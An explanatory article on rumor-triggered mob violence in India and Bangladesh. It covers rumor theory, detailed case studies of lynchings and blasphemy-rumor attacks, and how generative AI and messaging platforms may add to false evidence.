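# Rumor-triggered mob violence and generative AI

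## How a rumor can lead to a mob attack

Rumor-triggered mob violence is an attack by a crowd on people it believes guilty of something because of an unverified story. Such attacks are much older than the internet. Since about 2012, however, many such stories in India, Sri Lanka, Myanmar and Bangladesh have spread by phone through WhatsApp and Facebook, and lynchings and riots have followed. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, arrived after many of these attacks. It makes it much easier to produce a picture or recording that seems to prove the story. How much this adds to the danger depends on the other conditions for an attack and on how a story gets from one person's phone to a crowd in the street.

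India has the longest record of these attacks. *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a study by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues based on fieldwork in four Indian states, reports more than a hundred lynchings in India between 2015 and 2019. Many of the victims were Muslims, Christians, Adivasis (indigenous peoples) or Dalits (whom the caste system ranks below everyone else). They were usually accused of killing, stealing or smuggling cows, which many Hindus hold sacred. Rumors about child kidnappers led to over 40 deaths, including the 2018 killings known as the "WhatsApp lynchings".

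### The basic terms

A rumor is an unverified claim that passes from person to person, and it may turn out to be true. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) defines rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". Statements are "instrumentally relevant" when people find them useful, typically for understanding an unclear situation or protecting themselves in a dangerous one. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, several explanations of what had destroyed the city circulated. One of them, that the energy came from splitting small particles, was correct, but it was still a rumor because the people repeating it had no secure evidence. A parent who receives an unconfirmed warning about a kidnapper likewise doesn't know whether it is true, but cannot safely ignore it.

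Misinformation and disinformation are both false. The difference lies in what the person spreading the claim knows, as Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, explain: people who spread misinformation believe it, and people who spread disinformation know that it is false. The same video can therefore be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation an hour later, when a worried father sends it to his relatives. (Banaji and colleagues use "misinformation" more loosely, for deliberate deception as well.)

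In a lynching, a crowd punishes one or a few people for a supposed offence without a trial, often by killing them. In a riot, crowds attack people and property across a neighbourhood or town. In South Asia, "communal violence" means violence between religious or ethnic communities, and it can take either form. The word "riot" can mislead because it suggests a spontaneous fight between two sides. Banaji and colleagues point out that fact-finding missions in India have shown many such episodes to be organised pogroms, which are planned attacks on a minority.

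### Six steps from claim to attack

The path from rumor to mob attack has six steps: someone makes a claim, someone attaches apparent evidence to it, people circulate it, enough of them believe it, a crowd gathers, and the crowd attacks.

The claim may start as a lie, a mistake or a guess. The apparent evidence is often a photograph, a video or a screenshot. It may be recycled footage, meaning real images presented with a false account of what they show, or where or when they were taken. Indian WhatsApp users showed Banaji and colleagues messages containing images and clips, some with a voice-over, that purported to show child kidnapping or kidney theft.

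Whether a rumor circulates is hard to separate from whether people believe it, because people judge a message largely by who sent it. Users repeatedly told the same researchers that the immediate sender was among the most important factors in deciding whether to forward a message. They would accept even a message that looked fake if they trusted the sender. Those who had doubts often kept quiet out of respect for the sender. In *Rumors on the agenda*, Fine, Nord and colleagues (2025) explain that people keep quiet because it is awkward to tell a friend or relative that they are wrong.

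The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani writes in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor* that a substantial part of a group has to accept a claim before its members can act on it together. Once a view has spread widely, people who still doubt it come under pressure to conform, and seeing others act on a rumor makes it more credible. A neighbour who doubted the message may stop doubting after seeing fifty people run down the road. Shibutani adds that in the heat of mob action people act on reports they would otherwise question.

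Banaji and colleagues found that in almost every documented case, attackers or bystanders used WhatsApp or a similar service to spread accusations about the victims, to assemble the crowd quickly, and afterwards to share images of the violence. Those images caused more fear and sometimes more violence, so images of one attack can serve as apparent evidence for another.

Most false claims don't come close to causing a mob attack. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 items of false content that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated, all of them made or altered with AI, or probably so. They asked whether each item was substantially false, whether enough people believed it, and whether the believers had the means and the motive to act. They judged that 66 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed them. Fact-checkers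 choose claims that look important, so the harmless share of all false content is probably larger.

### Eight features that help a rumor along

Eight features recur in accounts of attacks in South Asia. Each makes particular steps easier.

1. The claim describes an immediate threat to children, fertility or something sacred, which gives people a reason to circulate it at once and to gather before anyone has checked it.
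2. The claim concerns a target whom people can recognize and reach, such as a named neighbour or a stranger passing through, and without one a crowd has nowhere to gather and nobody to attack.
3. Apparent evidence accompanies the claim, which is a step in its own right and also helps belief.
4. Local language and detail, added when someone makes the claim or adapts it during circulation, turn a distant story into one about this district.
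5. Trusted people deliver the message repeatedly, which drives both circulation and belief.
6. A hostile story about the target's group, meaning a long-repeated claim that the group is dangerous, already exists and makes the new accusation easier to believe.
7. A call or an occasion to gather, often with organizers behind it, brings believers to one place at one time.
8. Officials respond weakly or late, so that nobody with authority contradicts the rumor while belief is forming, and nobody stops the crowd from attacking.

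An attack does not need all eight features. Banaji and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the caste or religion of people killed over child-kidnapping rumors, and found that those who forwarded the warnings acted on a general mistrust of strangers. The sixth feature is weak in those killings but obvious in killings over cows, where the victims are disproportionately Muslims and Dalits. *Sociological perspectives of social media, rumors, and attacks on minorities* (Roy, Singh and Kamruzzaman, 2023) examined five attacks in Bangladesh and put most of the blame on religious extremism, a lack of legal protection and the failure to punish earlier attackers. Because all five cases ended in violence, the study cannot show how often the same conditions exist without leading to an attack.

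In 1969, a rumor nearly led to an attack in the French city of Orléans. *How Idle is Idle Talk* (Donovan, 2007) recounts the case in a history of rumor research. People said that young women were disappearing from dress shops, drugged and sold abroad into sexual slavery. Most of the shops' owners were Jewish. The rumor combined a threat to the young with targets people could easily find, and an old antisemitic suspicion made it plausible. The town seemed ready for violence, and government and civic bodies responded with an intense public campaign against the rumor. Afterwards, townspeople still told researchers that there was no smoke without fire. The campaign may have prevented an attack without changing many minds, but one case is not enough to establish that.

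### Why some rumors grow

The best-known account of why rumors spread at all comes from the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) they proposed that the amount of rumor in circulation, R, varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, i, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, a:

R ∼ i × a

The formula multiplies a subject's importance by its ambiguity, so if either is zero there is no rumor. People do not pass on trivia, however unclear, and they do not need rumors about a serious matter when everyone knows the facts. A report that a stranger tried to take a child scores high on both importance and ambiguity. Few subjects are more important to a village, and until the police say something, nobody knows whether it happened. Fine and colleagues set out a later version that divides the product by the audience's critical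 ability, a factor that another researcher, Chorus, proposed in 1953. They concede that all these quantities are hard to measure. Shibutani says nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship, though the formula does identify the important variables.

A more damaging criticism, described by Donovan, came from Knopf, who studied rumors around the American race riots of 1967 to 1969. Allport and Postman treated ambiguity as a condition that people find themselves in, but Knopf argued that it comes partly from existing conflict. If two groups distrust each other, a scuffle or a missing person looks like a possible attack. Without the hostility, much of the uncertainty would disappear. On this view, a rumor turns a hostile belief into an apparent fact. Some support comes from a Detroit rumor clinic, which took calls about rumors in the same period. The city had many real racial incidents that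 callers could have distorted, yet the great majority of calls were about general fears.

The two accounts lead to different practical advice. Prompt, accurate news should shrink a rumor if ambiguity is simply a lack of information, but it will do less if the ambiguity grows out of hostility, because people will interpret the news with the same hostility. Knopf's version seems to fit accusations against a religious minority better, while the original formula seems to fit a panic about unknown strangers better. Neither predicts violence, because R measures how much people talk. More recent work tends to keep the formula and add to it. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) includes trust in official information, novelty, emotion and position in a social network.

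### WhatsApp and Facebook

People who have each other's phone numbers use WhatsApp to send private messages, either one-to-one or in groups. Since 2016 it has used end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The company cannot read the rumors people send, and researchers cannot trace them to their source. Banaji and colleagues had to rely on messages that users chose to show them, and they say they cannot know how representative these were. A message spreads only when someone sends it, and the recipient usually sees a familiar name above it.

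Much of Facebook is public. Anyone can set up a page, and an algorithm ranks posts for each user, largely by predicting what that person will react to. A stranger with no local contacts can therefore reach a very large audience, and the company can see what is spreading. Posts also move between the two services, since a user can save a public post and send it to a family group. Facebook content can spread on paper as well. Before a 2013 attack on Hindus in the Pabna district of Bangladesh, people handed out printed copies of a Facebook page, according to Roy and colleagues.

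### What AI adds, and for whom

A generative AI model is a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text, images or recordings and uses them to make new ones. Synthetic media are images, audio and video that such a model has made or altered. A threat model, a concept from computer security, can help in judging what synthetic media add to the path from rumor to attack. It describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what a given technology adds to each step. Synthetic media are plainly relevant to the step of apparent evidence. Whether AI also affects belief or the gathering of a crowd must be judged separately for each step.

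Model-level mitigations work inside the AI system itself. The model may refuse a request or answer carefully when someone asks whether a rumor is true, a filter may block an output, or the developer may build in a watermark (a hidden signal that a matching detector can find). Platform-level mitigations, such as limiting forwarding or removing posts, belong to the service that carries the messages. Which of these can help depends on the person, and three kinds of people matter here.

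People who deliberately fabricate an accusation want others to believe it, and some want it to lead to an attack. They can be very hard to find. Roy and colleagues report that Bangladeshi police never identified the owner of a Facebook account in a Hindu's name that had posted an insult to the Prophet Muhammad before a deadly clash in 2017. A refusal by an AI model delays such people, but they can still recycle footage, which requires no AI, or use an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run these models, and their makers cannot enforce safeguards afterwards.

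Other people make inflammatory content for money or attention and may not care what it is about. *Hate for profit* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, traced one such business to 128 Facebook pages and groups, run from Sri Lanka and aimed at Britain, with a combined audience of 1.6 million. Nearly all carried anti-migrant material, much of it AI-generated, though a few occasionally posted in favour of immigration. The operator sold courses on how to earn money from political posts, and taught students to use ChatGPT to find trending topics and produce content on them. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that he claims to have made 300,000 US dollars from Facebook pages. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) reports that a BBC investigation later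 found similar pages run from Sri Lanka and other countries. ISD does not connect the network to any attack. People who work for profit probably respond to cost, and if a model refuses to make one kind of picture, they have little reason not to make another.

Other people forward a rumor because they believe it, and never use an AI tool. Donovan writes that most people who study rumors have observed that the vast majority of those who spread them believe them. In India, Banaji and colleagues met users who thought it was their civic duty to pass on even unverified warnings about suspicious outsiders, and others who liked to be first with local news. The same researchers concluded that prejudice and ideology explain the spread of most of the false content that helps to form mobs, and that ignorance and poor digital skills explain much less of it. A person can sincerely believe a lie about Muslims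 because it suits what they already think of Muslims. A model can't stop sincere forwarders by refusing requests, because they don't make any. Its safeguards can affect them only indirectly, by reducing the amount of convincing false evidence they receive or by marking it so that somebody else can detect it.

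## Warnings about child kidnappers in India and Bangladesh

Warnings about child kidnappers usually don't name anyone. The sender describes a gang operating in the area and urges parents to keep watch, and people who forward the message can feel they are helping their neighbours. Those who believe it must then decide for themselves who the kidnappers are. In India in 2018, they repeatedly picked strangers who had stopped to ask for directions or had just spoken to a child.

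### The safety video from Karachi

The best-known evidence for these warnings came from an abduction that a child welfare group in Pakistan staged for a safety video. In the video, a man on a motorbike appears to snatch a child from the street. According to BBC's *Social media rumours in India*, he then returns the child to his friends and holds up a sign about how quickly someone can kidnap a child in Karachi. Somebody cut this ending from the version that went viral in India in June 2018. Messages sent with it claimed the abduction happened in Bangalore and told people to look out for "child-lifters", the usual Indian English term for child kidnappers.

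The edit needed no AI and very little skill. Without the sign, viewers had no indication that the abduction was staged or that the street was in Pakistan, so a new caption could claim that the crime had happened where they lived. The BBC attributes an estimated 10 deaths to mobs that formed as the clip spread. It is hard to know how many attackers had watched it, because several other clips were circulating at the same time.

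One video showed a photograph of dead children lying side by side. A man said in Hindi that police in Tamil Nadu had found the bodies in a container with their kidneys and livers missing. According to the Indian news site Scroll.in, he told viewers to send the video to all their WhatsApp groups and insulted anyone who would not. The children had died in Syria, in the chemical attack on Ghouta in August 2013, according to an article published by the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp — And Destroyed A Village* traced the picture in another clip to blogs that had used it a year earlier to warn of a flesh-eating monster.

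The worst of the killings took place in the hills of northern Maharashtra, far from Tamil Nadu. A later video, posted by a Marathi-language channel on June 29, 2018, described men in traditional clothes who were behaving suspiciously and had tried to abduct a baby much closer to those hills, near the town of Sakri in Dhule district. Frontline's *Lynching of nomads in Maharashtra* reports that police said the video went viral and blamed some of the violence on it. They detained the man who ran the media company behind the video, which he had apparently taken down by then. Unlike the Syrian photograph, the video gave local details, in the local language, and its description of the culprits would fit almost any group of travelling nomads.

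### How a stranger became a suspect

Accounts of these attacks often include small acts of kindness to children. A taxi driver in Dhule told Scroll.in that people there had beaten a transgender woman because she gave a child a sweet. The week before, he had handed out sweets to street children at a hill station, as he usually did, and the locals questioned him. They let him go only when he answered in the local Adivasi language. The Washington Post's *How misinformation on WhatsApp led to a mob killing in India* recounts how five friends on a trip to Handikera, in the southern state of Karnataka, offered chocolates to children coming out of school on July 13, 2018. A crowd in the nearby village of Murki later killed one of the friends, an IT worker.

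On June 8, Nilotpal Das and Abhijit Nath, two young men from the city of Guwahati, stopped at a village in Assam to ask for directions. Residents who had received WhatsApp warnings about child kidnappers beat them to death. News Arena's *8 years on, Abhijit-Nilotpal lynching* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a court convicted 20 people of the killings and acquitted 25.

An officer investigating the attacks in Maharashtra told the newspaper Mint that no police station in the affected areas had received a complaint about a kidnapped or missing child beforehand (Khanna, Ghadyalpatil and Das, 2018). However, the states with lynchings were also among those with many child abductions, according to an article on the website of the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation in Bengaluru. Parents may therefore have had good reason to fear kidnapping in general, even if the particular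 gang they had heard about did not exist. That would make the warning easier to believe and harder for officials to dismiss.

### Rainpada, July 1, 2018

Rainpada is a farming hamlet of about a thousand people, most of them Adivasis, in Dhule district. By the summer of 2018, the rumors had been circulating there for months. Young people who leave such villages to study or work usually stay in the village's WhatsApp groups. A student from another small village told BuzzFeed News that the messages reached his village through forwards from people like him. One of his groups included the head of the village council, a police liaison and members of the leading families. People without smartphones heard the story from neighbours. In a hamlet six miles from Rainpada, some parents had stopped going to the fields because they feared leaving their children alone.

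The district's police chief told Scroll.in that his officers had spent six weeks sending out WhatsApp messages and newspaper announcements to say that the gangs did not exist. A farmer in the area explained why this might not have worked. Local television had first warned about kidnappers and then, some days later, called the story false. It had also shown innocent people elsewhere in India being beaten as kidnappers, and viewers took the beatings as evidence for the rumor because they reasoned that nobody would beat people without cause.

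On June 30, about 30 members of the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi community, nomads who live mostly on alms, arrived in the nearby town of Pimpalner and pitched their tents. One victim's wife said they always reported to the police in a new place, and Modak reports in the Indian Express that the men had done so this time too. If so, the police knew who the strangers were but the villagers did not.

The next day was Sunday, when Rainpada holds its weekly market. A police inspector told the Pulitzer Center that at about 9 am five of the men got off a bus near the village, sat down under a tree to eat and gave a biscuit to a young girl. (Unnithan (2018), in *Death By Whatsapp*, counts seven nomads, two of whom got away.) According to the police and defence lawyers, a 22-year-old student raised the alarm and began to question the men. Others joined in, asking the men who they were and where they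 had come from.

By 9:30 the questioning had become a chase. Vishwas Gangurde, a mason on his way to work, saw the men try to hide in a stream. The crowd dragged them out and beat them all the way to Rainpada. Sakharam Pawar, a member of the village council, heard the noise from his doorstep around the same time and thought it was a drunken brawl. When he went to look, about 40 people were beating the five men while a few hundred watched and cheered.

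Over the next hour or so, Gangurde, Pawar and a few others managed to push the men into the council office, a single small room, and lock them in. Gangurde telephoned the police. Attackers hit him and Pawar. Meanwhile, people in the crowd called friends in other villages, who came on motorbikes, some with sticks and stones. The police inspector said the crowd grew for about 40 minutes before it stormed the office. Gangurde says the crowd broke in an hour before the police arrived, which would make it about 11 o'clock.

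The police set out from Pimpalner just after 11 and took almost an hour to get there. Gangurde says he had warned them to expect hundreds of people, but only five or six officers came, and the crowd attacked them and injured two. He says the five men were still alive at that point, but the police say it was too late to save them. At about 4 pm the sister of one of the dead men rang his phone. One of the attackers answered and told her to look for her relatives at the police station.

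The five men were Dadarao Bhosale, Bharat Bhosale, Raju Bhosale, Bharat Malve and Agnu Ingole. All of them died of head injuries.

Much of this remains uncertain. Police first told The Wire that the men arrived at 11 am, and The Quint put the attack at about 11:30. An earlier time is more likely, because Gangurde and Pawar each told a different reporter that it was about 9:30, and the police left their station at roughly 11. Estimates of the crowd range from 200 to more than 3,500. The reported ages of the dead also vary, from the late twenties in one report to the late forties in another.

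A larger and faster police response could plausibly have saved five lives, even after every other step had gone wrong. A handful of villagers had got the men behind a locked door, but by Gangurde's account the police needed nearly two hours to cover about 20 kilometres. Pawar told Frontline that the state had promised the village a police station years earlier and never built it.

Police identified many of the attackers from videos bystanders had filmed and posted to WhatsApp groups, and arrested 28 people. Two defence lawyers said their clients sincerely believed the men were kidnappers and, since their own children were safe, had no regrets. A court later sentenced seven men to life imprisonment, and the judge blamed social media rumors for the fear that led to the killings.

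### Why the death counts differ

The BBC counted at least 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years. The dead were 25 men, four women and two people whose gender the BBC could not establish. The attacks took place in 12 Indian states, and 20 of the 23 fell between April and July 2018. To find the incidents, the BBC searched more than 30 million English-language news articles published between February 2014 and July 2018 for keywords and narrowed them to 6,000 key incidents. Staff then looked for confirmation of each incident from a wire agency and a news website, or from at least three news websites if no agency had covered it.

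Other counts from the same months look inconsistent because they include different things. Firstpost's count and the one in BOOM's *Dhule Lynching Takes Death Toll Due To Fake News To 23* both appeared just after the Rainpada lynching.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firstpost | 14 | May 20 to July 1, 2018 | Lynchings based on social media rumors |
| BOOM | 23 | Up to Rainpada | Deaths due to false news |
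| BuzzFeed News | 29 | From May 2018 | 16 lynchings that officials linked to misinformation on WhatsApp |
| BBC | 31 | Two years to July 2018 | 23 fatal attacks that several outlets reported |
| IndiaSpend, quoted by the Pulitzer Center | 33 | January 2017 to July 2018 | 69 incidents of mob violence, fatal or not |

The figure from IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, best shows how dangerous a single attack was. If 33 people died in 69 incidents, at least 36 of the incidents killed no one. BOOM called Rainpada the first lynching of this kind in Maharashtra that year, although Khanna and colleagues had counted 14 mob incidents there since June 8, presumably because most of the 14 were beatings that the victims survived.

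India's home ministry kept no official record of mob lynchings, so all these numbers depend on what journalists noticed. The BBC's method probably misses killings that only Hindi or regional newspapers covered. It may also exaggerate the rise in 2018 somewhat, because reporters were looking for more cases after the first few. Mobs were killing people before WhatsApp. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings in India between 2000 and 2012, though that figure covers killings for any reason. Still, 20 fatal attacks in four months over nearly the same story are hard to explain by increased reporting alone. WhatsApp responded in July 2018 by limiting how many chats Indian users could forward a message to.

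### Prejudice, or fear of strangers?

The study by Banaji and colleagues is the main evidence against an explanation many commentators gave at the time, which blamed inexperienced users who had only recently come online and could not recognise a false video. In 2019 the researchers spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh, through 65 in-depth interviews and 16 focus groups. They also interviewed 10 experts and examined more than a thousand items that users had received or forwarded. WhatsApp funded the work through a research award, but the researchers still criticised the company.

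They put warnings about kidnapping and kidney theft in a category they call "overwhelming content", along with footage of road accidents, floods and dead bodies. People share this material because it shocks them. A second category is nationalist and bigoted messages, such as the claim that Muslims are responsible for overpopulation. A third is messages with religious themes, including images that purport to show Muslims killing cattle or luring Hindu women into marriage.

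The researchers' main conclusion is that prejudice does more than digital illiteracy to spread the falsehoods behind mob violence, but they based it largely on the second and third types. The users most likely to share hateful material were technically competent Hindu men from the upper and middle castes. People with weaker digital skills, especially women, Dalits and Muslims, were less likely to forward it. The researchers make an exception for kidnapping rumors, which they attribute to mistrust of strangers.

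The killings mostly fit that exception. The Gosavis belong to a Hindu mendicant tradition, and nothing suggests that anyone at Rainpada attacked them over religion. But some people were already hostile to nomads, even though the warning did not mention them. An investigating officer told Khanna and colleagues that people in Maharashtra had treated the Gosavis and another nomadic community as criminals, and attacked them, long before social media. One farmer near Rainpada complained to Scroll.in that the nomads kept coming all that way to beg. On June 26, five days before Rainpada, a mob in Ahmedabad killed a 40-year-old woman from a community of snake charmers over the same rumor. Prejudice seems to explain whom people suspected better than why they forwarded the message.

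Some versions did bring in religion. BuzzFeed News saw a clip in which a woman puts on a burqa before leading a child away. A similar video, of a man in a burqa holding a child, was scripted and performed by amateur actors. It had more than 29 million views on YouTube before it was deleted. *Staged videos fuel religious hate and misogyny in India*, an article on the website of MCAC, a US state agency that shares intelligence, describes how people believed it was real. The same warning can therefore draw on suspicion of different groups, such as Muslims or nomads, depending on the place.

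The evidence on digital skills is also less clear for kidnapping rumors. In the region around Rainpada, only 63 per cent of people could read or write, and the student who described the village groups said he disbelieved the rumors because he was better educated than his neighbours. Yet the person who raised the alarm was also a student, and 26 of the 28 people arrested were WhatsApp users in their early to mid twenties. The interviews by Banaji and colleagues do not settle the question, because they found many of their interviewees through local organisations and activists and spoke to ordinary users, not members of a mob. The interviews are good evidence of why people say they forward such messages, but not of how much each motive contributed to a killing.

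### The bridge rumor in Bangladesh

A year after Rainpada, another version of the rumor spread in Bangladesh, mostly on Facebook. It claimed that a large bridge being built over the Padma river required human heads and that kidnappers were collecting children. The idea that a large bridge needs a human sacrifice is old in the region. The project's managers publicly denied the story in early July 2019. Later that month, people in the northern district of Netrokona caught a man with the severed head of a murdered child, which seemed to confirm the rumor to those inclined to believe it.

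On July 20 Taslima Begum Renu, a mother of two, went to a primary school in Dhaka to ask about a place for her child. Some parents there did not recognize her and began to question her. Staff tried to protect her by taking her into the head teacher's office, but a crowd broke into the locked room, as had happened at Rainpada. They dragged her out and beat her to death.

Bangladesh's police chief, Javed Patwary, said that month that mobs had killed eight people over the rumor and that none had been a kidnapper. Mobs had attacked more than 30 others. Renu's case is hard to explain by prejudice against a minority or a despised community. She was a Bangladeshi woman in her own capital city, a stranger only because the other parents at the gate did not know her.

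### Drone thieves and new kidnapping rumors

This kind of rumor doesn't have to involve children. In mid-July 2025, people in western Uttar Pradesh began saying that thieves were using drones to choose which houses to rob. The fear spread to more than 300 villages in at least a dozen districts, according to The Week's *Drone rumours trigger panic night patrols across villages in western UP* (2025). One village hired a man to patrol at night with a flashlight and a heavy stick. He told a reporter that he didn't know whether the story was true, but that nobody could take the risk.

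The fact-checking site BOOM described how the rumor grew in a village in Amroha district. One night in July, the village head and his neighbours watched red and green lights circle overhead. By the next morning, people in the local WhatsApp groups were attributing the lights to a gang of robbers. ThePrint reported that grainy clips of supposed drones were spreading on WhatsApp and Facebook, and that police had no evidence of any criminal gang using drones. Some of the false evidence was physical. The Week's *Gang using pigeons with lights to spread fake drone rumours in Muzaffarnagar* (2025) reports that police there arrested two men on suspicion of strapping coloured lights to pigeons.

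By early August, police had opened 17 cases and made 29 arrests over the rumors, and several districts had banned unauthorized drones, according to The Week's *UP's Shahjahanpur cracks down against drone-crime 'rumours'* (2025). The rumors still spread east. In October, NewsDrum reported that police in Rae Bareli had arrested five men over the lynching of Hariom, a 38-year-old whom a mob mistook for a drone thief as he walked to his in-laws' home.

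The kidnapping rumors have continued as well:

- In June 2026 a mob in Odisha stripped and assaulted a young woman from Delhi who was working as an intern for a charity, and also attacked her colleague. Police arrested 20 people, several of them juveniles, according to Stephen, in *Mob strips, molests Delhi NGO intern after kidnapping scare*.
- In November a group in Lucknow tied up and beat a woman with a mental disability. Rediff's *Police Detain Three After Woman Assaulted Over Child-Lifting Rumour* (2026) adds that a video of the assault went viral.
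- The same week, villagers in Chhattisgarh beat two young men who had come to sell necklaces, then handed them to the police, who found them innocent, as the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026) reports.

None of these reports connects an attack to AI-made material. This is weak evidence that AI played no part, because early news stories seldom establish who made a clip or which clip the attackers had seen. In October 2026, a reel and an audio recording spread the claim that kidnappers had taken 123 girls in Pune within 22 hours. Police found nothing to support the claim, according to Bhatkhande's *Pune Police Debunk Viral Claim Of 123 Girls Kidnapped In 22 Hours*. The recording could have been generated by software or made by anyone with a phone.

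In the one recent case where police published the origin of a video, it was recycled footage. People in Bhopal were sharing it in February 2026 as proof of a kidnapping. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal News* (2026) reports that police traced it to a toll plaza in Uttar Pradesh in August 2019. It showed the aftermath of an incident in which drunk young men wrongly accused a boy of kidnapping children while he was waiting for transport.

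## False evidence of blasphemy in Bangladesh

A blasphemy rumor in Bangladesh is usually about a named person, whereas kidnapping warnings leave people to work out who the kidnappers are. A picture on Facebook seems to show that this person, a Hindu or Buddhist, has insulted Islam. A crowd then attacks the person's whole community, including families with no connection to the picture. Muslims make up about 90 per cent of the population. The share of Hindus, the largest minority, fell from 13.5 per cent in 1971 to 8.5 per cent by 2021, according to figures that Roy and colleagues quote.

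The accusation works only if people believe that the insult exists and that the named person is responsible for it. Producing an insult takes almost no skill, since an insulting picture is an offence in itself and doesn't have to look like a photograph of a real event. Linking it to a person is harder. In four well-known cases, the links were a Facebook tag, an account that its supposed owner may never have used, a hacked account, and the shrine where somebody had left a copy of the Quran.

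### Ramu, September 2012

Ramu, a subdistrict in the far southeast of Bangladesh, has a Buddhist minority. On September 18, 2012, someone tagged Uttam Kumar Barua, a young Buddhist who worked for a small-industries agency, in a Facebook picture of a burning Quran. Tagging can make a picture appear on a person's profile even if they did not post it. Twenty-six of his Facebook friends "liked" the picture, according to a government inquiry described in The Daily Star's *Ramu attack was well-planned*. There was no violence for the next eleven days.

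On the evening of September 29, a polytechnic student visited a friend's phone repair shop, signed in to Facebook and made a scene about the picture on Uttam Barua's profile. The Business Standard's *Ramu violence* reports that the two friends said they took screenshots. The writer Kaberi Gayen reports that, according to police and witnesses, news of the picture then spread by Bluetooth, which sends files directly between nearby phones. People could therefore have seen the picture without a Facebook account.

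The Bangladeshi human rights group Odhikar sent investigators to the area. Odhikar's *The simultaneous destruction of Buddhist and Hindu temples with flammable substances* describes how a local official of a group affiliated with the Awami League, then the ruling party, came across the picture at about 7:30 pm and argued with Uttam Barua on the phone. At about 9 pm the official led a procession to demand Barua's punishment. A public meeting and another procession followed. The Awami League's subdistrict president joined the second procession as it entered a Buddhist neighbourhood. The crowd soon grew to a few thousand men, who looted the temples and set them on fire. Odhikar's account is good evidence of who led the processions, but it does not show that the leaders wanted the arson.

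Many of the attackers came from elsewhere in trucks, pickups and three-wheelers, according to The Daily Star's *Tearing out the soul*. The attackers destroyed 12 temples and more than 50 houses in Ramu. Higher counts, such as the 18 monasteries that BOOM reports, probably include neighbouring areas. A Supreme Court lawyer quoted in The Daily Star's *In Ramu, kerosene was supplied by one party, trucks by another* gave figures of 13 or more temples in Ramu, four in Ukhiya and two in Patiya.

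The government inquiry concluded that somebody had planned the attack at least ten days ahead and carried it out in four phases: stirring up religious feeling, assembling people quickly, provoking the crowd, and sending it to loot and burn. The committee listed 205 people as involved but could not find out who had made the plan, or where or when. The delay the committee cited is weak evidence of planning, because a picture can sit unnoticed on a profile for eleven days. The attackers' equipment is better evidence, because a crowd would have trouble collecting petrol, gunpowder, bitumen and old tyres in one evening, and somebody had to arrange the trucks. The committee also found that the duty officer at the local police station had failed to grasp how serious the situation was, and that proper security at the start could have contained it.

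Investigators disagree about how the false evidence was made. The committee described a tagged photograph, while The Daily Star's investigation found that somebody had pasted the insult onto an image of Uttam Barua's page. On either account, Barua did not post the picture. The Business Standard's *From Ramu to Borhanuddin* reports that somebody knocked on his door that evening to warn him about the mob, and that he left and never came back. The Daily Star's first report instead said that neighbours saw police take him and his mother away at 11:30 pm. Police still charged him later. According to The Daily Star's *Victim of lie, victim of law*, they also began formal steps to confiscate his family's few belongings, and even other Buddhists blamed the family for the attack.

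### Nasirnagar, October 2016

Rasraj Das was a fisherman with little education who lived in Nasirnagar, in the eastern district of Brahmanbaria. In 2016 a Facebook account in his name posted a picture that placed the Hindu god Shiva on the Kaaba, the building in Mecca that Muslims face when they pray. The owner of a local internet shop shared the post and said it came from Das. A dubious news site also reported it, according to Global Voices' *There's a Scary Pattern of Phony Facebook Posts Used as an Excuse* (2016).

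On October 30 a mob beat Das. The same day, about 3,000 people vandalised and looted 17 temples and 58 houses, according to The Business Standard. The newspaper identifies the attackers as members of two Islamic organisations, Ahle Sunnat Wal Jamaat and Hefazat-e-Islam. It does not date the original post, so it is unclear how long afterwards the violence began. BOOM puts the damage at 150 homes and at least 20 temples. Six days later, residents stopped another attempt to attack Hindu homes.

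Police found that someone had used the picture to stir up hatred and organise the attacks. It is less clear who posted it. Residents told a television reporter that Das could not have run a social media account. Others alleged that a local Awami League politician got one of Das's cousins to create the account, then used it to settle a business dispute. About five years after the attack, BOOM reported that police had still not said who was responsible. Das spent two and a half months in jail before a court released him on bail.

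If the allegation about the business dispute is right, the person who made the false evidence may have wanted only to ruin one fisherman. The organisations that brought thousands of people into the streets could have had different aims. Nobody has established that a single planner was behind both the forged picture and the mob at Nasirnagar.

### Borhanuddin, October 2019

In Borhanuddin, on the southern island of Bhola, a young Hindu named Biplob Chandra Baidya told the police that somebody had hacked his Facebook account. Two days later, a crowd gathered to demand his punishment for a post from the account that had offended Muslims. The police had already taken Baidya into custody when the crowd clashed with them. Four people died and hundreds more were injured.

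Officers soon arrested two other men, saying that one had hacked the account and the other had phoned Baidya to demand money. This suggests that the post began as blackmail, but The Business Standard published its account within days, before any court had tested the evidence. Most of that account comes from the police, who had taken part in the deadly clash. Baidya's complaint is the strongest evidence because he made it before a crowd gathered.

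The deaths at Borhanuddin came from a confrontation between protesters and the police rather than from a lynching or an attack on a minority neighbourhood. False evidence of blasphemy can also endanger the people who believe it.

### Cumilla, October 2021

The false evidence in the eastern city of Cumilla was a real video of a real scene. On October 13, 2021, during the annual Hindu festival of Durga Puja, a copy of the Quran appeared on the lap of a statue of the god Hanuman at a temporary shrine. BOOM reports that one Muslim man had put it there, and that another filmed it and called on Muslims to protest. The Lowy Institute (2021), an Australian think tank, reports that the accusation was also broadcast live on Facebook. Attacks on shrines in the city began the same day.

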